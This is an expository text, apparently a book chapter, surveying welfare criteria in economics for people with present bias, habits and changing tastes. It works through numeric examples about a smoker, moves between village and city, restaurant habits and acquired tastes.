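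In their 2004 draft, Gul and Pesendorfer make a more technical objection. Suppose a cigarette gives pleasure of 1 today and does harm of 1.5 tomorrow, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. The smoker counts the harm as 0.81, so smoking is worth 0.19 to her and she smokes. Under the long-run criterion the harm counts as 1.35, so smoking is worth −0.35 and she should not smoke. A second person gets 0.19 from the cigarette today and suffers no harm. She also smokes, and by the long-run criterion she should. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that the criterion's result depends on when utility arrives, which cannot be inferred from choices.

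But the two people behave alike only on the day itself. The day before, the first values tomorrow's cigarette at −0.19 and would lock it away, while the second values it at 0.10 and would want to keep it. Advance choices therefore tell them apart, and the objection fails for the very person it was meant to cover. (This is the extension to present bias whose two formulas, as we saw earlier, don't match.)

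### Asking every self

David Laibson and others have proposed a stricter test, which treats a person as a series of daily selves. Under this test, a policy improves a smoker's welfare only if every one of those selves gains.

Locking up Tuesday's cigarettes fails the test. She is better off by her Monday and Wednesday preferences, but on Tuesday she loses the 1 unit by which smoking beat abstaining. Leaving the cupboard open also fails, because she would object to it on Monday. The test likewise gives no answer for any single cigarette she smokes against her earlier wishes, since smoking it shows that she would be worse off without it by her preferences at the time.

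It can still be used to judge longer commitments. Suppose that without a lock she would smoke on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and that each cigarette harms her the next day. The table shows how much each day's self gains from a lock, counting only that day and later ones.

| Self | Lock for Tuesday only | Lock for Wednesday only | Lock for both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Tuesday | −1 | +2 | +1 |
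| Wednesday | +10 | −1 | +9 |
| Thursday | 0 | +10 | +10 |

The two-day lock makes every self better off. Tuesday's self gives up a cigarette, but she cares more about keeping Wednesday's self from smoking. Wednesday's self also gives up a cigarette, but she avoids the harm from Tuesday's cigarette.

However, the result depends on the starting point. If the cupboard already has a lock for Wednesday, extending it to Tuesday cuts the Tuesday self's gain from 2 to 1, so she would veto the change. Monday's self would veto removing the lock. Whatever arrangement is in place tends to survive, which is why Gul and Pesendorfer consider the test unduly biased towards the status quo. The test also blocks some policies that people would choose for themselves, including the lock this smoker wants on Monday.

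The test also depends on an assumption about the past. Economists usually suppose that Tuesday's self does not care what happened on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel object that no choice could confirm this, because nobody can choose what they consumed in the past. A Tuesday self who was proud of having abstained on Monday, or who envied Monday's self for smoking, might judge the options differently.

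### Better if the alternative is never chosen

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a welfare criterion that works for any pattern of choices. They separate the options a person chooses between from the circumstances of the choice, such as its timing or how the options are presented. They call x unambiguously better than y, written xP\*y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances.

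P\* may leave some pairs of options unranked, but it never forms a cycle. If each of several options were better than the next, and the last were better than the first, the person could not choose any of them when all were on offer. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P\* ranks more pairs than any other relation that never places an available option above the one chosen.

Our smoker chooses to abstain on Monday and to smoke on Tuesday, so neither option is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel's method can still put limits on the value of the lock. Suppose she would pay up to $2 for it on Monday, but on Tuesday would accept it only if paid at least $1. Then the lock would make her better off if she were paid more than $1 to take it, and worse off if it cost her more than $2. Between those amounts, her Monday and Tuesday choices conflict, so the method can't determine whether the lock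 would make her better off.

As a habit forms, P\* can stop ranking the options and later reverse its original ranking. Suppose that before she was used to smoking, a cigarette would have given her a pleasure of 4 instead of 6. She would have chosen to abstain on both days, since 4 is less than the 5 at which she counts the harm on Tuesday, and abstaining would have been unambiguously better. At 6, she wants different things on different days, so P\* doesn't rank the options. If the habit grows until a cigarette gives a pleasure of 12, she will smoke on Tuesday and also want to on Monday, so smoking is unambiguously better. P\* can't be used to judge whether she was better off before the habit, because that would require judging the tastes themselves.

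The gap is smaller when present bias is weaker. At β = 0.5 she is in conflict with herself when the pleasure is between 5 and 10, but at β = 0.95 only when it is between 9.5 and 10.

But even slight present bias leaves a wide range of choices unranked when the harm is far away. Suppose a period is a day, β is 0.95, and there is no other discounting. A smoker can have a cigarette worth 1 today or a benefit to her health worth H in 100 days. If she decides once and for all today, she will choose health as long as H is above 1.05. But health is unambiguously better only if she would choose it however the choice is presented, including when someone makes her a new offer every day. The day before the benefit is due, she would swap it for anything worth more than 0.95H immediately. Foreseeing that, she would accept anything above 0.95 × 0.95H a day earlier. Repeating this step back to today makes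 waiting worth only 0.6 per cent of H, so health is unambiguously better only if H is above about 169. Bernheim and Rangel accept that for someone like this their criterion may be useful for judging short delays but not retirement saving. Smoking is more like retirement saving, because most of the harm comes decades later.

### The same choices, described differently

Gul and Pesendorfer find one consistent ranking where Bernheim and Rangel find a conflict, because they describe the options differently. For Bernheim and Rangel, a smoker chooses between abstaining and smoking on Tuesday, and she does not always choose the same one. For Gul and Pesendorfer, abstaining with a packet of cigarettes on the table is a different option from abstaining without one.

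Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the description of an option include only what bears purely on the chooser's experience, and leave out anything that bears even partly on the act of choosing. If descriptions included the act of choosing, we could remove any conflict between her choices by treating "smoking, as chosen by her on Monday" and "smoking, as chosen by her on Tuesday" as different options. But a planner deciding on her behalf would then be offering a third option, "smoking, as chosen by the planner", and none of her choices would help him decide.

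A packet on the table affects both, because it determines what she can choose and is unpleasant to resist. Under this rule, the packet stays out of the description and the conflict remains. But Bernheim and Rangel accept that other economists may draw the line elsewhere. If we treat menus as the objects of choice, P\* will agree with Gul and Pesendorfer, as long as she always prefers the locked cupboard when she decides in advance. If, like Noor's smoker, she is already tempted when she chooses the menu, the conflict returns.

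### Which choices can we ignore?

Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard a choice if the person misunderstood what was on offer, whether through inattention, a failure of memory, a bad forecast or slow learning. They call such a choice a mistake if it contradicts what the person chooses under better conditions. In their example, an American visitor to Britain looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. He knows which side the traffic comes from but isn't thinking about it at that moment, and nobody would conclude that he preferred to be hit.

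They apply this to addiction using their earlier argument that drug cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. If the sight of the packet disrupted our smoker's forecasts, we could ignore her choice on Tuesday. Only Monday's choice would be left, so abstaining would be unambiguously better.

The rule can also require discarding Monday's choice, if she wanted the lock because she had forgotten what a craving was like and so made a wrong forecast. Present bias alone is not grounds for discarding a choice. A woman who knows exactly how she will feel on Wednesday, and still counts that feeling at half its value, understands her options correctly. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion therefore does not settle which of her choices should count, although economists designed the long-run criterion for people like her.

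They also consider filling the gap by counting only decisions that a person makes all at once and ignoring those made in stages. For someone spreading a fixed budget over time, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the first moment. If that moment is short, this is close to the long-run criterion. The first moment takes priority because only then can she choose for the whole period. Her later choices cannot show what she would have wanted for the days already past. The best plan therefore depends on when the problem begins. If a planner starts it on Tuesday, when a woman wants to smoke, her preferences at that moment take priority.

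Many smokers started young, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest that we might regard all of a young child's decisions as suspect. An economist could replace them with the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. For the boy who smoked before he could plan, those people might be adults with the same tastes who had never smoked. But someone would have to decide what counts as the same tastes, and an adult may turn down a first cigarette because it appeals less at 30 than at 15.

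### Circular choices

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant independently proposed a relation similar to P\*. As Bernheim and Rangel describe it, one option is better than another if the person always chooses it when those are the only two options, regardless of how the choice is framed. Looking only at pairs is simpler, but it can rank options in a circle. A smoker might choose one cigarette over none, ten over one, and none over ten. Under Rubinstein and Salant's relation, every option would then be worse than one of the others, so there would be no best option.

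Bernheim and Rangel would also look at what she takes when all three are available. If she takes one, then one is unambiguously better than none, and none is unambiguously better than ten. Ten is no longer unambiguously better than one, because she chose one when ten was available, and this breaks the circle.

Hiroki Nishimura's transitive core uses only the pairwise comparisons, but keeps one only if it agrees with all the others. It ranks x above y only if every option at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, and every option no better than y is also no better than x. It doesn't rank one cigarette above none, because ten is better than one but not better than none. The other two comparisons in the cycle fail in the same way. If she would take any of these three options over twenty cigarettes, the core ranks twenty last but leaves the other three unranked, so it can't determine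 how much she should smoke.

Neither approach resolves the conflict between Monday and Tuesday. Rubinstein and Salant's relation doesn't rank the two options, because her choice between them changes with the day. To use the transitive core, we would first have to decide which day's choice to use. In later work, Rubinstein and Salant instead assume that some known process distorts a person's underlying preferences, and infer those preferences from the choices. If we assume that the process is present bias, we again set β to 1.

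### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden gives up the search for a consistent preference. Under his opportunity criterion, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if what they want keeps changing. Thoma (2020), in *Wellbeing and Human Development*, places Sugden's 2018 book *The Community of Advantage* in the contractarian tradition, in which rules must be justifiable to each person who lives under them. Sugden thinks economists should address their recommendations to citizens, not to a planner, and should show each citizen that a proposal serves her interests as she understands them.

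This works well for many changes of taste. If a woman wants tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, a café that sells both serves her well, and nobody needs to find out which she really prefers. It also avoids arguments about which self should have authority, because she can do what she wants each day.

The smoker, though, wants fewer options. The lock removes one, so under the criterion it counts as a loss on Tuesday, although she would have paid for it on Monday. An economist could justify the lock to her on Monday but not on Tuesday. A shop that sells locks adds to her opportunities on Monday by letting her reduce those she will have on Tuesday, and the criterion needs another rule to decide which matters more. Sugden's answer relies on a person who accepts responsibility for all her actions, past, present and future, whatever she wanted at the time. Such a person would not complain on Wednesday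 that she had been free to smoke on Tuesday. That is a reasonable attitude to take towards one's own life, but a woman who asks for a lock evidently doesn't take it.

Habits raise a further problem because they can harm a person without reducing what she can buy. In the drug example, the clean person and the addicted person have the same income and face the same price, so they have the same opportunities every year. But the clean person abstains, while the addicted person spends almost a third of each year's income on a drug that she would commit to avoiding. If we count only opportunities, her habit has not harmed her. We could say that abstaining has become too hard to be a real opportunity for her, but we would have to go back to her preferences to decide how hard is too hard.

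## Which tastes should judge a change of tastes?

The smoker who wants a lock on her cupboard has one standard but struggles to keep to it. The case is harder when a habit changes the standard itself. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to love it. After calm reflection, with nothing tempting her, she would refuse to go back. The move may have been a mistake by the tastes she had in the village, but it was a success by the tastes she has now.

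### Village and city

The table gives the value of each place to two people, depending on where they are used to living.

| Person | Value of the village | Value of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Restless person, used to the village | 4 | 6 |
| Restless person, used to the city | 7 | 5 |
| Settler, used to the village | 8 | 5 |
| Settler, used to the city | 4 | 10 |

The restless person always prefers the place she doesn't live in. Each move is an improvement by her tastes at the time, but after two moves she is back where she started and has paid for both. Jacobs describes this kind of trap, usually called a money pump, and the usual reply, which is that a person who notices the pattern can stop paying. But going in circles is not always a failure. Day shows that tastes that turn against a good after heavy use can produce cycles of choice, and he sees this as an explanation of ordinary variety.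 For example, someone who alternates between seaside and mountain holidays may be happy doing so.

The settler has the opposite problem. Wherever she lives, she thinks it is the right place, so each way of life endorses itself.

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares judging welfare by changing tastes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this explains why economists assumed fixed tastes for so long. But such a rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

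### Judging by chains of improvements

Von Weizsäcker proposes comparing two ways of life indirectly, by asking whether a person could get from one to the other through a series of improvements. In an improving sequence, the person prefers each new bundle of goods to the previous one, judging by the tastes that the previous one gave them. If such a sequence leads from A to B and none leads back, B is better than A.

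This gives no answer for the restless person, because improving sequences lead both ways. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* quotes a similar childhood fantasy of the philosopher Jon Elster, who imagined a walk on which he could reach any point without going uphill, because the landscape kept changing as he moved.

To rule this out, von Weizsäcker requires preferences to be "adaptive". Someone who is used to A but prefers B must still prefer B to A after getting used to B. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris must not wish to be back in Berlin once they are used to Paris. Fixed tastes meet this condition, and so do the settler's. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker calls tastes like the restless person's "anti-adaptive".

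The condition is not quite enough. Add a town to the example, and suppose a person's rankings are as follows:

- Used to the village: town, village, city
- Used to the town: city, town, village
- Used to the city: village, city, town

Whenever this person moves to a place they prefer, they still prefer it to the place they left after the move. Yet three such moves take them from the village to the town, then to the city, and then back to the village.

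Von Weizsäcker therefore adds three assumptions for bundles of two goods. First, small changes in the goods or the tastes must not reverse a strict preference. Second, more of every good must be better. Third, if two sets of tastes give different indifference curves (curves connecting bundles that a person likes equally) through the same bundle, those curves must not meet anywhere else. With more than two goods, he also needs a condition he calls a triangle inequality. He then proves that if preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence returns to its start.

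He also proves a converse. If no improving sequence returns to its start, and what a person eventually buys on a given budget does not depend on their initial tastes, then their preferences must be adaptive. There is also then a function V, which he calls a quasi-utility function, that is higher for B than for A exactly when an improving sequence leads from A to B. V does not change as tastes change, so it can serve as a consistent standard for comparing A and B.

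The proof is difficult in general but easy in one special case. Suppose we can compare utility across tastes, and that any way of life is worth most to people who are used to it. Moving from A to B then raises utility, judged by the tastes of people used to A, and getting used to B either raises it further or leaves it the same. Utility therefore rises with each move, so the sequence can never return to its start.

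Most of the habits in earlier sections do not fit this special case, because getting used to a good lowers the utility of a given amount of it. They can still be adaptive. Suppose a person spends r on restaurants and g on other goods, and that utility is

(r − 0.8 × last year's r) × g

For someone with settled spending, a fifth of r is above the habit, so raising r by 1 per cent raises the amount above the habit by 5 per cent. That increase is worth as much as 5 per cent more of other goods, which gives V = r⁵g.

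Now take someone used to spending 10 on restaurants and 2 on other goods. They would refuse to switch to 7.3 and 17, because 7.3 is below their habit of 8. But someone used to 7.3 and 17 would refuse the opposite switch, which would cut their utility from 24.8 to 8.3. Both ways of life endorse themselves, like the settler's. V can still rank them, because the first person could get to 7.3 and 17 in three steps:

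| Restaurants | Other goods | Utility of staying | Utility of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| 8.1 | 8.3 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The last step leads to 7.3 and 17. V rises from 200,000 to about 352,000 along the way, so no improving sequence leads back.

### Where myopic choices end up

In this example, V is also a long-run utility function, because it predicts what a myopic person will eventually buy. In 1976, Pollak found a condition for such a function to exist when habits are linear and spending on each good changes linearly with income. In these cases, a single utility function explains long-run purchases if and only if the purchases could have come from an additive short-run utility function, meaning a sum with one term for each good. The restaurant formula meets this condition, since its logarithm is log(r − habit) + log g. The condition may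 not hold for a person whose enjoyment of wine depends on the food served with it. Pollak's result disproved a conjecture that von Weizsäcker published in 1971.

Pollak also argued that a long-run utility function need not measure welfare even when it exists. The restaurant example shows why. Suppose the person has an income of 12 and has always spent 6 on restaurants and 6 on other goods. They now start choosing freely, but without foresight:

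| Year | Restaurants | Other goods | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Long run | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Each year's choice is better than repeating last year's, so the choices form an improving sequence, and V ranks the end above the beginning. Yet utility falls from 7.2 to 4. V describes where myopic choices settle, which may be worse than where they began.

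The purchases also don't show that the person is worse off. As in the first restaurant example, adding a term for the habit leaves every purchase unchanged, but if we add twice the habit, utility rises from 16.8 to 20. V is the same under both formulas, so we can't use it to distinguish a harmful habit from a beneficial one.

Von Weizsäcker's defence is his Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, a person who can choose between an improving sequence and staying put will choose the sequence, knowing that their tastes will change along the way, as long as they expect never to end up back where they started. He considers this a weak assumption because people generally want improvement even though they know it will change their tastes.

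Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds the axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. The restaurant figures support him. With δ = 0.9, staying at 6 and 6 is worth 72 and the improving sequence is worth about 53, so a foresighted person would turn down the improving sequence. The axiom therefore fails in the cases where we most want to know whether a habit is harmful.

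Vanberg also worries about coercion. V ranks 7.3 and 17 above 10 and 2, but a person used to restaurants would refuse to switch in one jump. A planner who trusted V might force the switch, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. That would be an odd result for von Weizsäcker, who holds that a free person's choice is legitimate simply because it is theirs. Vanberg points out that if this is so, nobody needs a single correct ranking.

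Von Weizsäcker does see a role for changes that people would reject in advance. He describes entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have voted against but come to like, and he counts this as an advantage of markets over majority decisions. But the settler would also come to approve of wherever she was sent. Approval after the event shows that people have adapted, but we need other evidence to tell whether they are better off.

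### When throwing income away helps

A foresighted person can avoid the slide in the restaurant example, but may also do things that look absurd to a myopic person. Suppose utility in each period is √(c − 0.8 × last period's consumption), where c is current consumption, and past consumption was 5. The person has an income of 10 in each of two periods, cannot save, and does not discount the future.

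| First-period consumption | First-period utility | Second-period utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | √(10 − 4) = 2.45 | √(10 − 8) = 1.41 | 3.86 |
| 9 (discarding 1) | √(9 − 4) = 2.24 | √(10 − 7.2) = 1.67 | 3.91 |

Throwing away a tenth of their income makes this person better off, because it weakens the habit they carry into the second period. A temporary extra unit can do harm, but an extra unit in both periods would still raise the total, to 4.13, as Rozen's gains monotonicity requires.

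The example depends on consumption having just doubled. If past consumption had been 10, discarding 1 would lower the total from 2.83 to 2.67. The example also depends on the ban on saving, because moving the unit to the second period would raise the total to 4.19.

Ljungqvist and Uhlig (2009), in *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation*, found a much larger effect in a well-known model of share prices that John Campbell and John Cochrane published in 1999. The model explains several puzzles, including why shares earn so much more than safe assets. Its habit is external, meaning that it depends on everyone's average consumption. Ljungqvist and Uhlig calculated that if a government made everyone consume 10 per cent less for one month a year, and destroyed what they didn't consume, people would gain as much as from a permanent rise of nearly 16 per cent in consumption.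 With an internal habit of the same form, households would choose to destroy goods themselves.

Ljungqvist and Uhlig prove that with ordinary linear habits, if consumption has been growing steadily, destroying part of it in one period always lowers welfare. In the Campbell–Cochrane model, by contrast, the habit reacts non-linearly to consumption within the same month. Consumption is normally only about 6 per cent above the habit. After a month of destruction the gap is smaller, which makes it more sensitive to the next change in consumption. When consumption recovers, the gap grows by more than it shrank, and the habit can fall even as consumption rises.

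Campbell and Cochrane (2015) confirmed the result in their reply, *The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction*, but traced it to the model's monthly steps. The model holds the sensitivity of the gap fixed for each month, however much consumption changes. When they recalculated the sensitivity every day and let consumption fall and recover gradually, the recovery retraced the fall and destruction was always harmful. They agree that a good model should not recommend destruction, and note that in one continuous-time version a government could make everyone better off by cutting off the electricity for a millisecond.

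Their reply disposes of the 16 per cent gain, but not of the two-period example, which uses a linear habit and a sudden rise in income. They also point out that an economist could add to the model's utility function any term that depends only on total consumption. No individual can affect that total, so behaviour and share prices would stay the same, but the welfare effect of destruction could change completely. With this argument they can keep the model as an account of share prices, but they must give up any claim that those prices reveal welfare.

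### Today's tastes or tomorrow's?

Pollak (1975), in *The Intertemporal Cost of Living Index*, faced a practical version of the problem. A statistician comparing the cost of living at two dates has to choose which date's tastes to use. Even without habits, a person's willingness to give up baby food for foreign holidays differs between ages 25 and 50. Pollak wrote that the choice "is not a matter for technical economic analysis", though he found the case for current tastes convincing.

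Philosophers have proposed several answers, which we can test on the restless person and the settler. We assume that both now live in the village and that their tastes change soon after they move.

The simplest rule is to judge a change by the person's present tastes. Under this rule, the restless person should move and, once she has moved, should move back. The settler should stay, even though she would value the city more than anything she has known once her tastes had changed. The rule also implies that people never have a reason to acquire a taste for its own sake, and it favors whichever way of life comes first.

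We could instead use the tastes a person will have after choosing, since she will have to live with the result, but those tastes depend on what she chooses. The restless person will regret either choice and the settler will approve of either, so the rule can't help them decide.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), recommends a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. If present tastes get weight w and future tastes get 1 − w, moving to the city is worth 5w + 10(1 − w) to the settler, and staying is worth 8. She should move if w is below 0.4. The restless person should move from the village whatever the weight is. Once in the city, she should move back only if w is above one third, so giving enough weight to her future tastes stops her moving back and forth. Pettigrew lets past selves count too, and doesn't think rationality requires any particular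 weights, so two equally rational settlers could make opposite choices.

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. Bykvist argues that we should compare lives by how strongly the person would favour each one while leading it, and ignore how they would feel about a life they do not lead. For the restless person, this means comparing 4 in the village with 5 in the city, so she should move to the city and stay there. Once there, she will always prefer the village, but that preference doesn't count because it is about a life she won't be leading.

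| Rule | Restless person | Settler |
|---|---|---|
| Present tastes | Moves back and forth | Stays |
| Tastes she will have | Regrets either choice | Approves of either choice |
| Weighted mix, half on present tastes | Moves back and forth | Stays |
| Weighted mix, a quarter on present tastes | Moves once | Moves |
| How strongly she favours the life she leads | Moves once | Moves |

The rules in the last three rows compare numbers across different tastes, but a person's choices don't show how those numbers compare. If we doubled both of the values the settler has once she is used to the village, she would make the same choices with those tastes, but the village would be worth 16 and she should stay under all three rules. Comparing values across tastes is like comparing the happiness of two people. It may be easier within one life, because a settler who has lived in both places can remember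 both, but her memory of the village may depend on what she likes now.

### Getting used to very little

Comparing how strongly people favour their own lives gives a troubling answer when someone has adapted to hardship. Suppose a girl has never been to school. She values her present life at 8 and school at 5. If she went to school, she would value it at 7 and her old life at 1. Keeping her out of school ranks higher by her present tastes, by a mix with any weights and by Bykvist's comparison, because she is so content without it.

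Elster calls this kind of adaptation sour grapes, after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In his view, it happens without the person noticing, unlike deliberately changing what one wants. He also distinguishes it from learning. A person who has tried two options and learned which they prefer should not change their mind just because one becomes unavailable. This gives a reason to discount the girl's contentment, since she has never tried school. The test is less helpful for the settler. She has tried both places, but her tastes still change every time she moves, and discounting all such tastes would leave us nothing to judge by.

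Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked people about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said it was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Yet widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not protest until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.

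Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy or get an education. Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten central capabilities. By this standard, the girl should be able to go to school, however content she is. Critics object that someone has to decide what belongs on the list. Nussbaum replies that the list protects opportunities without forcing anyone to use them, so a person with enough food may still choose to fast. The list is little help in judging the settler's case if both places offer good schools and hospitals. A smoker's lung disease would count as a harm even if she had come to endorse smoking, but we could not use the list to decide whether a craving for restaurants had made someone worse off.

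Von Weizsäcker links his own condition to Elster's sour grapes, but the tendency that makes Elster suspicious makes improvement a consistent idea for von Weizsäcker. Their conclusions may be closer than this suggests. The girl would refuse to start school full time, but she might welcome an hour of lessons a week, then a morning, then a whole day. If she saw each step as an improvement and no series of improvements led back, von Weizsäcker's method would also rank school above her present life, without any list. If she refused even the first hour, the method would give no answer, while Sen and Nussbaum would still say she was missing something important.

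### Wanting to want something else

People also have opinions about their own tastes. Albert and Hahnel quote Bertrand Russell's remark that we may prefer bridge to poetry and still think it better to prefer poetry. On their reading, John Stuart Mill's reason for thinking so is that a cultivated mind can get more pleasure out of the world.

Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, describes a woman who wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If she doesn't like it now, the concerts she would later choose look like a waste of time, but if she already likes it, she has no taste to acquire. Hayashi's solution is that she cares about her later self, and judges that this self would be happier with the new taste.

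In the model, a person ranks combinations of three things: what they consume now, the life they lead from the next period on, and the preferences they give their next self. There are two main axioms. Current consumption must not affect how the person ranks the other two, which sets aside the direct effect of past consumption found in ordinary habit models. And once the person has settled on the next self's preferences, they must rank future lives as that self will. Along with standard technical conditions, these axioms give the formula

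U = W(c, φ(U′))

where c is current consumption and U′ is the next self's utility by that self's own tastes. The function φ converts U′ into a value for the present self, and it can be different for each set of tastes the next self might have. W combines that value with the utility of consuming c.

Suppose an evening at home is worth 5, and a concert is worth 2 with the woman's present taste and 9 with the new one. If she counts the utility of a music-loving self at 80 per cent, the new taste makes a future evening worth 7.2 to her. Ignoring discounting, she would give up to 2.2 units of utility today for a music appreciation course. If she counted it at 50 per cent, the concert would be worth only 4.5, less than an evening at home, and she wouldn't take the course.

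Hayashi calls this attitude non-paternalistic because the woman lets her later self pursue whatever it wants, but also paternalistic because she decides which desires to create and how much they matter.

The same model describes someone who wants to become more patient. In earlier work, Hayashi found that people who start with enough wealth and patience invest in becoming more patient, which leads them to save more and invest in patience again. People who start with too little of both become poorer and less patient.

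Following the model, we could ask the woman at the party how much she would pay to avoid acquiring a taste for smoking, even if she knew she would later endorse it. Her answer would show how she judges the change before it happens, which her daily cigarette purchases could never show. But ten years later she might pay just as much to keep the taste. The settler would likewise pay to keep her village tastes while she lived in the village and her city tastes once she lived in the city.

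Von Weizsäcker objects that preferences over preferences only bring back fixed tastes at a higher level. Hayashi's model doesn't require the higher-level tastes to stay fixed, since each self has its own, but we must then decide again which ones to trust. Scale also remains a problem because, as Hayashi points out, an observer cannot separate the scale of the later self's utility from the weight the present self gives it. If a woman refuses the course, the observer cannot tell whether she doubts that music would make her happy or doesn't care much about the person she would become.

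In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), B. Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and David Zuckerman propose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When people evaluate the future, they give some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have. The balance depends on a trait called mindset flexibility. Hayashi notes that successive selves in this theory can disagree about how to evaluate the changes.

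The weights resemble Pettigrew's, but they describe how people choose, not how they should choose. A flexible settler would leave the village, while a rigid one would stay. Choosing one's outlook can also make hardship easier to bear. If the girl has no school to go to, deciding to value the life she has may be the best thing she can do. But if a school opens the following year, the outlook that helped her may lead her to decide not to go.
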